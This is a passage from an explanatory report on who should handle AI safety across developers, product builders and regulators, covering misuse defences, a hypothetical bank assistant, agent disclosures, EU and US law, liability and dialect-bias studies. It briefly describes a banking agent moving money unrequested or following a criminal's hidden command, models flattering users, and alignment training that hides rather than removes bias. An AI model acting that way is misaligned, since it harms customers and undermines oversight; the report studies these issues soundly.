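Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The danger is in the web page or attachment, which the criminal never has to show the model, so a model asked to write the email can't distinguish it from an honest one.

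Suppose, for illustration, that people ask a model for 100,000 persuasive emails and 100 of the requests come from criminals. If the requests look the same, the model can refuse 90 of the criminals' requests only by refusing about 90% of all requests, including about 90,000 honest ones. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can do much better because they can use the link in the email.

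Narayanan and Kapoor give other examples of requests that don't show how the answer will be used. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon would mostly ask questions that ordinary biologists also ask. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for an accurate summary of a true news story and add a misleading context later. A student's essay question may or may not be homework. In each case, they want most defences to be outside the model, at the point where somebody tries to use its output to do harm.

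They limit the argument mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and several other failures. They also accept exceptions within misuse. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse requests for them. They first listed sexual images made without a person's consent as another exception, but a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. Many developers still refuse all requests for nude images, because this inconveniences users much less than refusing all requests to write emails would.

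In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some measures work best in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that a general rule for or against either is therefore unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions, so the two sides differ mostly over how common the exceptions are.

A fault in a model can reach every product that uses it, and correcting it once in the model takes less work than having thousands of builders work around it. Small builders may be unable to correct it at all. The model's developer can also act before anyone has found every harmful use.

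The kind of harm therefore matters a great deal:

| Harm | Where to act first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | Outside the model | Honest and criminal requests look alike |
| Cheating on homework | Outside the model | The model doesn't know what the essay is for |
| An agent with too much access | The product | The builder chooses what the agent can reach |
| Sexual images of children | The model | The output is harmful in any setting |
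| Private data memorised in training | The model | The developer controls the training data |
| Flattery and deception | Mostly the model | The same habit can appear in many products |
| Worse answers in a dialect | Both | The developer can retrain, and the builder knows the users |

The model developer can still be responsible for safety measures outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it is easier to judge an account from hundreds of requests than to judge each request as it arrives. Often only the company that hosts the model can judge accounts this way, and Narayanan and Kapoor want all such companies to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

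Hacking has become a harder case since 2024. Existing defences may not recognise an attack on a previously unknown flaw, so there is more reason to restrict models that can find such flaws, such as OpenAI's Astra. But the restrictions on Astra also limited legitimate security testing, the kind of drawback Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted.

A safe model can also become less safe inside a product. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which further training on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. In other experiments, making small changes to a model's standing instructions or connecting it to a collection of documents had a similar effect.

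Goh and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's government technology agency, tested two of its public chatbots with 1,600 simple prompts and 33,600 more elaborate attacks based on them. They tested each chatbot as a whole, as a user would encounter it. The two chatbots responded quite differently, which the researchers attribute to their different settings and purposes. The tests found problems early enough for the teams to work on them before release. But the researchers warn that such testing could shift the burden away from the companies that make the models, and say it should add to those companies' own tests.

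### Giving each task to whoever can do it

In their risk-management profile for general-purpose AI, Barrett and colleagues say an organisation should take on a safety task if it has enough information or capability to do something useful, if it could develop that capability, or if it is much better placed than others in the chain. They treat this as a minimum expectation, but the guidance is voluntary.

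The first test can assign the same task to several companies, while the second assigns it to the best-placed company, even if none is especially well placed. Including capabilities that a company *could* develop means that a developer can't avoid testing for bias by never having built a test.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes a similar division, but also considers how much each company contributed to the risk. The organisation that uses the AI would keep the main responsibility, but a company that caused a problem would still share responsibility even if it could no longer fix the problem. Under Barrett and colleagues' rule, that company might have no task left. Neither proposal settles who must pay compensation, which depends on the law.

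### The bank's four failures

Under the rule, it is fairly clear who is responsible for the data leak once somebody knows the cause. If the assistant had access to the wrong records, the bank should correct that access because it controls it. If the model had memorised the customer's data in training, the developer should remove the data and retrain the model. The bank should start the investigation because it has the conversation and the access records, but it may need the developer's help to rule out memorised data. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) warns that poor records across a supply chain can create a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another.

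The rule divides the work well in the case of the unequal advice. The bank should compare the answers and send the results to the developer, who can retrain the model. The rule is less helpful if the developer refuses because the dialect matters to only one of its thousands of customers. The bank could choose another model or send people who use the dialect to human advisers, but both cost money, and the rule doesn't specify how large a difference in advice justifies the expense.

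Both companies can do something about the flattering investment advice. The developer can change the training that rewards agreement, which would help users of many other products. The bank knows that the customer is about to risk all her savings, and it can stop the assistant from approving investment plans or require a human adviser to review them. Ideally both would act. But each could wait for the other, especially if the developer sees investment advice as the bank's business and the bank sees flattery as a fault in the model.

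Responsibility for the unrequested transfer is easier to assign. The bank decided to let the assistant move money, so it should require customers to confirm each transfer. This would prevent most unrequested transfers, whether the model misunderstood an instruction, acted on its own or followed a criminal's hidden command. The developer should still investigate why the model acted as it did, because other companies may have given it similar powers without requiring customers to confirm its actions.

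The rule also can't assign a task that nobody has thought of, such as testing whether the assistant approves bad plans more readily in dialect. Either company could have run this test. Barrett and colleagues separately advise organisations to identify foreseeable uses and harms, so a careful company might have found the problem that way.

### What agent developers publish about safety

A bank that buys an agent instead of building one would depend even more on what other companies tell it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects public information about 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. Of these, 12 worked mainly through a chat window, five controlled a web browser or device, and 13 automated work for businesses.

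| Published safety information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Developer refers to a general safety framework | 15 |
| Some results from the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented tests by an outside organisation | 3 |

Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers ran their own models. The other developers relied on another company's models, and almost all the agents outside China used GPT, Claude or Gemini. Nine of the 13 business agents let customers choose between models from different providers, which makes it easier to leave a provider but gives the builder more combinations to test.

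The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four came from companies that make their own models, as did the three agents with documented outside tests. The Index includes no such card for an agent that one company built on another's model, even though responsibility is most divided for those agents.

A system card for the underlying model is a poor substitute for one for the agent, because the agent's tools, memory and permissions also affect what it does. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), Staufer says many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model.

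HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, illustrates the problem. HubSpot supplies the templates and uses only OpenAI's models. Its customers fill in the instructions and decide whether an agent needs approval before it acts. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will do with their agents, and the customers can't inspect the model. An outside company has tested Breeze's security, but HubSpot has not published the method or results.

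These figures cover only what companies make public. A company that tests its agent thoroughly but keeps the results private looks the same in the Index as one that runs no tests. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but Staufer and colleagues received substantial comments on only four of the 30 agents. The figures also predate the agents released in 2026. Still, a customer deciding whether to trust an agent lacks the same information, unless the developer will share its test results privately.

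### When the parts work but the product fails

Good tests of a model and a product can still leave people unsure what went wrong between them. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that current tests mostly examine a model by itself or a finished application from the outside, and overlook "cascades", in which one component's output changes what the next component does.

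In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and working late. Another company's AI service reads all of this and classifies it as a mental health crisis. The chatbot's server then receives a crisis response plan, and a language model writes a suitable reply. As a result, a passing moment of stress is treated as a serious case, with a formal report.

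Testing the language model alone might reveal nothing wrong, because its reply suits the crisis described to it. Testing the whole chatbot could reveal that it overreacts, if the testers thought to try an ordinary complaint from somebody who had been working late. But they still wouldn't know whether to change the database, the crisis detector or the rule that connects them, or which company should do it.

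The claim that separate tests miss such failures needs some qualification, because testing the whole product can detect them, though it often can't show what caused them. The example is also hypothetical, and Neumann and Singh do not measure how often real products fail this way. They propose examining cascades in addition to testing models.

Checking every combination would soon become impractical. If a product has six components with three settings each, testing each setting separately takes 18 tests, but testing every combination takes 3⁶ = 729. Agents make this worse because they may choose their tools while they work, so some combinations first arise when a customer makes a request. An openly available model helps only partly, since the software around it may still be closed to inspection.

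A cascade could also explain the bank's remaining problem. Suppose the assistant first uses another company's tool to translate dialect into the standard language, and the tool turns a customer's "I'm half minded to put it all in" into "I have decided to invest everything". The translation gets the investment and the amount right, so it passes a test of factual accuracy, but it loses the customer's doubt. The model gives honest advice to people who sound unsure, but tends to support people who say they have already decided. Neither company would find the cause by testing its own part in the usual way. The bank could find it by keeping the translated sentence along with the customer's message and the assistant's reply.

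## What do laws and public bodies require, and of whom?

European Union law gives different duties to the companies that develop AI models, the companies that build products on them and the organisations that use those products. The duties on severe risks already apply, but most of those meant to prevent discrimination do not start until December 2027. California and New York have also focused on catastrophes. People harmed by AI rely largely on general laws about defective products, privacy and discrimination.

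### Who must do what under the EU AI Act?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) entered into force in August 2024. It has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for foundation models, and another for AI systems, the finished products that people use. A "provider" develops a model or system, or pays someone else to, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its work. The bank in the earlier example is both provider and deployer of its assistant.

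| Role | Main duties | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training data | 53 |
| Provider of a model with "systemic risk" | Also test the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | 55 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check data for bias, make the system accurate and robust, assess it before sale, correct faults | 9, 10, 15, 16 |
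| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, supervise and monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months | 26 |
| Public bodies and some private deployers of high-risk systems | Also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use | 27 |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of computing.

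The strictest duties for systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, education and credit scoring. The bank's assistant would be high-risk if it decided who could have a loan, but the list does not include answering customers' questions, giving investment advice or moving money. Articles 9 to 27 would therefore not cover any of the assistant's four failures, even though two of those failures could cost a customer her savings.

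A short list of high-risk uses spares the makers of harmless products a lot of paperwork, but a company may try to avoid the duties by describing its product vaguely. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 that would make this harder. A system with many possible uses would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

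For high-risk systems, Article 26 of the Act, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces in its amended form, requires deployers to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority". If a deployer has reason to think that a system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator. Many of the responsible-AI staff in the interview studies had no comparable power. However, the article lets each organisation arrange its own staff, so an overseer may still have to persuade an executive to act.

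AI agents fit these rules less well. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which assumes somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that shares out scarce housing assistance. It has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single decision is clearly correct. They also find that the Act does too little to make agents' decisions fair.

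### When does changing a model make a company its provider?

Under Commission guidelines, which are not legally binding, a company that retrains somebody else's model becomes a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. If the developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the bank would have to use more than 10²⁵ to become a provider. If the bank used 10²¹ operations to teach the model about its accounts, that would be one 30,000th of the original amount. A company above the limit has to document only its own changes and new training data.

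The high limit spares small companies from documenting a model they did not build. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. A company could weaken a model's safety training, as in the experiments that Goh and colleagues cite, with far less than a third of the original computation.

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, modifies one substantially, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the bank bought a general office assistant and used it to score loan applicants, the bank would take over the provider's duties.

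The original provider would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to help the bank comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lists what this help includes: technical documents, known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing. An original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is fair to a company that never meant its product to judge loan applicants, but providers could also start putting such a clause in every contract.

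The supplier of a model inside a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider what information, access and help it will give. The 2026 amendments added AI models to this rule explicitly and made breaches punishable by fines. This gives small customers a rule to cite when a large supplier refuses to share information. They may still have to accept the supplier's wording, because the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can only recommend standard contract terms. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, adds that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles.

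### Which duties apply now?

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. They postponed those rules because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up enforcement authorities.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
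| 2 August 2026 | Fines for breaking the model duties; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make sexual images of children or of people who did not consent; marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

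The delay gives companies more time to comply but doesn't materially reduce the work, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm White & Case. The delay also leaves people who apply for jobs and loans without the protections for 16 more months.

A system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version indefinitely without meeting the duties. But systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

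The new ban on sexual images divides responsibility unusually clearly between providers and deployers. A provider breaks it by selling a system that is meant to make such images, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly make them, so providers have to anticipate misuse. Safeguards may include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images, so a business that makes ordinary pictures with a badly protected system does not break it.

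### How does the Code of Practice treat severe risks and discrimination?

Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't explain how. The Commission therefore published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the Code or by other means. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code creates a legal presumption of compliance, but the amending law states that such codes do not have this effect.

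The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the code's safety chapter, covers only providers of models with systemic risk. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the procedure these providers follow before a major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. They identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and add protections if they are not. They repeat these steps until every risk is acceptable, and must limit or withhold release until then.

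CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that every such provider must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

These risks closely resemble those in the companies' frontier safety frameworks. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely through the supply chain.

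Discrimination can easily fail this test. If a model gave worse advice to people who write in a dialect, the provider would have to consider this as a possible risk to fundamental rights. But much weaker models can have the same fault, so the provider could conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced abilities and stop assessing it. The Code doesn't leave that choice for biological weapons, which the provider must assess whatever it thinks of the risk.

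Civil-society groups raised this problem while the Code was still a draft. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), objected that the March 2025 version had moved discrimination and privacy to a list of optional risks. It attributed the change to a narrow reading of the Act, whose introduction gives harmful bias and loss of privacy as examples of what these models can cause. CDT's *Joint Letter CSO CoP* (2025) warned that the draft would be unfit as a model for later standards. The final Code partly met these objections by requiring providers to consider risks to fundamental rights.

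There is a reasonable case for treating the harms separately, because whether a model discriminates depends partly on how it is used, and a hiring program does not have to be advanced to be unfair. The high-risk rules address discrimination more directly, by requiring providers to check for bias and some deployers to assess the effects on people's rights. Those rules were due to apply about a year after the Commission published the Code, which does not itself make assessing discrimination compulsory. Because of the 2026 delay, they do not yet apply.

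### Which authorities supervise?

The AI Office supervises all general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments also put it in charge of most systems whose provider made the underlying model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office would usually supervise ChatGPT, for example, while a national authority would supervise a small company's chatbot built on the same model.

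This division could split the evidence about a single failure between a national authority and the AI Office. If that small company's chatbot gave dangerous advice, the national authority could examine the chatbot but would have to ask the AI Office for information about the model. If a national authority suspects a problem with a system that the AI Office supervises, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

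The AI Office has much stronger powers than the independent evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI. For the systems it supervises, it can demand access, inspect offices, question employees, impose fines and order systems off the market. How much it uses these powers will depend on its staff, and under the amending law the Commission should give it enough permanent experts.

Data-protection authorities can also stop an AI product. On 30 March 2023, well before the AI Act existed, Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It argued that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train ChatGPT, had not told people about it, and did not check users' ages. A fault had also exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding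 privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age question.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. The Garante could halt a product, but its powers came from the law on personal data. It could object to inaccurate statements about a living person or to a missing age check, but it had no general power to rule on whether ChatGPT flattered its users or could help someone build a weapon.

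Equality bodies investigate discrimination under older laws, but they often can't see how an AI system works. Article 77 of the AI Act entitles them to documents that companies keep under the Act. Since the 2026 amendments, they have had to request these documents through the market surveillance authority, but they keep any direct powers under other laws. They may find little to request before December 2027, because the duty to write most of the documents on high-risk systems has not yet started.

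The amendments also ease the conflict between deleting sensitive data, such as records of ethnicity, and testing for bias. Article 4a now lets providers and deployers use such data to find and correct bias if other data would not be enough and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. They may not share it with anyone else, so the bank could send the model's developer its test results but not the sensitive records behind them. For systems that are not high-risk, the article permits these tests but does not require them.

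All these rules assume that a supervised company can foresee and control its risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that autonomous agents weaken this assumption, and notes that a review for Britain's financial regulator described the same problem. If an agent chooses its own methods, a regulator may not find anyone who had meaningful control over the agent's actions.

### California and New York

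The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act, so states have written their own. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended more disclosure, outside assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm after release. It called this approach "trust but verify" and did not endorse a particular bill.

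California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows much of this advice. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with extra duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Large developers of frontier models, broadly as in California |
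| Which harms | Catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | Catastrophes of a similar kind |
| What they publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety procedures |
| When they report incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
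| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. This would help someone like Dave, who expected to have to blow the whistle without protection, but only if the danger was catastrophic. Neither law covers biased decisions, and neither would have required OpenAI to report that its April 2025 update flattered people.

Other state laws cover some of these harms. California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring developers and deployers to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but its legislature later postponed the law's start date.

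The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill included a proposed ban on state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. Trump argued that 50 different sets of rules would hold back American companies. Supporters of the state laws reply that removing them without a federal replacement would leave nobody in charge.

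An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so companies must obey SB 53 unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. The same will apply to the RAISE Act from January. The order criticised Colorado's law by name, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. It also called for a federal law to override state rules, except those on child safety. The order therefore opposed state protections against discrimination more directly than those for children.

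### Why did public AI institutes narrow their work?

Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. Its early plans covered harms to society as well as dangerous abilities. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

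The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented this as the logical next step in protecting the public. A small institute can also do better work on a few problems than on many, and Britain already has regulators for equality and data protection. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that the change could leave a wide range of harms unaddressed. Other regulators could take over the work on bias only if they had technical staff and early access to models like the institute's.

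In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would run voluntary tests for demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological weapons, examine foreign AI systems, and oppose foreign rules that the government considered burdensome to American companies. Critics thought the safety body was becoming partly an advocate for the industry it tested.

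Neither CAISI nor the British institute licenses models. Their influence comes from technical skill and companies' willingness to cooperate. Dropping bias from their work therefore removed no legal duty, but it made a public body less likely to find a bias problem before a model's release.

### Who pays after harm?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends its rules on defective products to software, including AI. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the product, which helps the injured person when a model and an application come from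 different companies.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. So none of the bank assistant's four failures would lead to compensation under it unless the customer also became ill.

Other laws fill part of this gap. People can claim compensation under data-protection law for misuse of their personal data, and under discrimination law for unequal treatment related to a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. EU payment rules generally require a bank to refund a payment the customer did not authorise. A bank that gives personal investment advice must check that the advice suits the customer.

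In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Industry groups had argued that the product rules were enough. They may be enough for physical injuries, but they exclude financial loss and discrimination, and the directive could have helped with those claims too.

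American courts are considering similar questions in lawsuits over chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot, died by suicide. The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that early stage and allowed claims that the app was a defective product to proceed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several others, which left the legal questions undecided.

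The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They claim that the company released GPT-4o despite knowing that its design encouraged emotional dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility in November, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed the same month, four of them over suicides.

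Plaintiffs in such a case have the difficult task of showing what the chatbot contributed to a death that may have had several causes. But a lawsuit can force a company to disclose internal messages and test results, which could show who knew about a danger and who decided to release the product anyway. Neither OpenAI's own account nor the New York Times investigation settled those questions for the GPT-4o update.

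The table below shows who must do each job under EU rules once the new product rules apply. An empty cell means that none of the AI, data-protection, equality, financial or product rules assigns the job to anyone in ordinary cases. Emotional dependence has two empty cells because the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems requires significant harm, and its thresholds for systemic risk are also high.

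| Harm | Who must prevent it | Who oversees this | Who compensates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of control | Providers of the most capable models | AI Office | Manufacturer, if a defective product caused injury or property damage |
| Sexual images of children or of people who did not consent | Providers and deployers | AI Office or national authority | Depends on national law |
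| Leak of personal data | Company that controls the data | Data-protection authority | Company that controls the data |
| Discrimination in hiring or lending | Employer or lender; also the system's provider from December 2027 | Equality body; also a market surveillance authority from December 2027 | Employer or lender |
| Worse advice in a dialect unconnected with ethnicity | | | |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | | | Manufacturer, for a medically recognised illness |
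| Unsuitable investment advice | Bank | Financial regulator | Depends on national law |
| Payment that the customer did not authorise | Bank | Financial regulator | Bank |
| Failure caused by parts that work properly on their own | System's provider, for high-risk uses from December 2027 | Market surveillance authority, from the same date | Manufacturer, for injury or property damage |

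## Where do the groups repeat or undo each other's work?

The groups repeat each other's work most clearly in research on how models reach their answers, where alignment researchers relearned lessons that other researchers already knew. Elsewhere, the groups' aims conflicted, or nobody checked how one group's work affected another's. Training meant to make models harmless left a hidden racial prejudice in place, and an attempt to show a wider range of people produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers. A system meant to protect teenagers led to some adults being asked for identity documents.

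Repeating another team's work is wasteful if the second team could have used the first team's result but didn't know about it. It is useful if the second team might get a different answer, because it uses another method or has less to gain from a good result, and if somebody compares the results. If the bank and the developer of its model unknowingly build the same privacy test, one of them has wasted its effort. But if the bank tests the developer's model on questions from its own customers, it may find a leak that the developer missed.

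### Human feedback and prejudice against a dialect

Alignment researchers train models on human ratings partly to stop them from producing hateful text, a goal fairness researchers share. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested whether this training also helps when nobody mentions race. *Nature* published the study that August as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

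Hofmann and colleagues adapted an experiment that sociolinguists had used since 1960, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and translations of them into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". They put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be…" and compared how likely the model was to continue with words like "intelligent" or "lazy". The two versions had the same meaning, so any difference had to come from the dialect. They also tested unpaired tweets, which are more realistic because people who use different dialects often write about different things.

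The 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with worse traits than Americans had associated with African Americans in any of a series of surveys going back to 1933. In an imaginary trial where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the statement was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court would decide a case this way, but the results show that dialect alone could change a model's decision.

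To examine the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had not had this training, with GPT-3.5, which had. They rated the five words each model associated most strongly with African Americans, or with the dialect, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When the question mentioned African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| When only the dialect differed | −1.15 | −1.03 |

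The open stereotypes improved greatly, with words like "aggressive" and "lazy" giving way to "brilliant" and "passionate". The small change in the hidden ones could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two therefore more than doubled, from 0.93 to 2.08. Hofmann and colleagues describe this as teaching models to conceal their racism. A more cautious reading is that the training improved the open stereotypes without changing the hidden ones. The comparison involves only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways.

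In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), Sun, Mao and colleagues found that alignment training could make a hidden bias worse. They compared versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B from before and after this training. Some prompts asked openly whether the model agreed that "black" was more related to a weapon. Others only asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "grenade" and "walkman", so an unbiased model would match "black" with the negative word about half the time. Training reduced biased answers to the open questions from 49.6% to 8.1%, but increased biased matches from 64.1% to 91.4%.

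They suggest that the aligned model treated "black" as a colour, so the prompt did not activate what it had learned about avoiding racism. To test this, they used versions of the smaller Llama 3 8B from before and after alignment training. They copied each version's internal activity for the word into a new question about whether it referred to a race or a colour. Activity from the aligned version favoured "colour", while activity from the earlier version did not strongly favour either answer. They then trained the aligned 8B model further on 431 prompts that used "black" and "white" ambiguously, each paired with an answer that treated the words as races. Its rate of biased matches fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, slightly below the neutral 50%.

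The 91.4% is weaker evidence of racial prejudice than it looks. The figure was 93.6% when Sun and colleagues told the model to consider the words purely as colours, but only 38.5% when they used names such as DeShawn and Jake. The model may therefore have learned that black is an ominous colour without applying this to people. They still count such a match as biased, because a reader could plausibly interpret it as racial.

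Tests on newer models suggest that the prejudice against the dialect remains. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. He asked them yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of short texts, each pair giving the same content in both dialects. On average, the models were 77 percentage points less likely to call the tone professional when the text was in African American English, and 31 points less likely to consider the writer hireable. All 19 models showed both differences.

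The hiring result was reversed for names. Every model was slightly more likely to call a person hireable if the text used a typically Black name instead of a typically white one. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the kind of discrimination that is easiest to audit, since anyone can swap two names on an application. This is plausible, but he did not compare the models before and after training. If he is right, a company could pass the best-known fairness test while its model still penalised people for the way they write.

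Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same paired tweets to test three models, including DeepSeek-V3. The bias was greater when a model rated both versions together than when it rated each alone, which matters for employers who use AI to rank applicants. It grew further when the prompt named the dialect. This makes Sun and colleagues' remedy of drawing attention to race look less certain, even though it helped in their experiment. Kondapally and colleagues also trained a model to give both versions the same score. This reduced the bias for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but did not work consistently when it compared them.

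Coordination would probably have exposed the problem sooner. The sociolinguists' method dates from 1960 and the paired tweets from 2020, so a company could have run the test before releasing GPT-3.5. It is less clear whether the company could also have fixed the problem, given the mixed results in 2026. The fairness researchers' tests were a useful second check, because developers usually tested only for open prejudice and a different method produced a different result.

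### Diversity in Google's image generator

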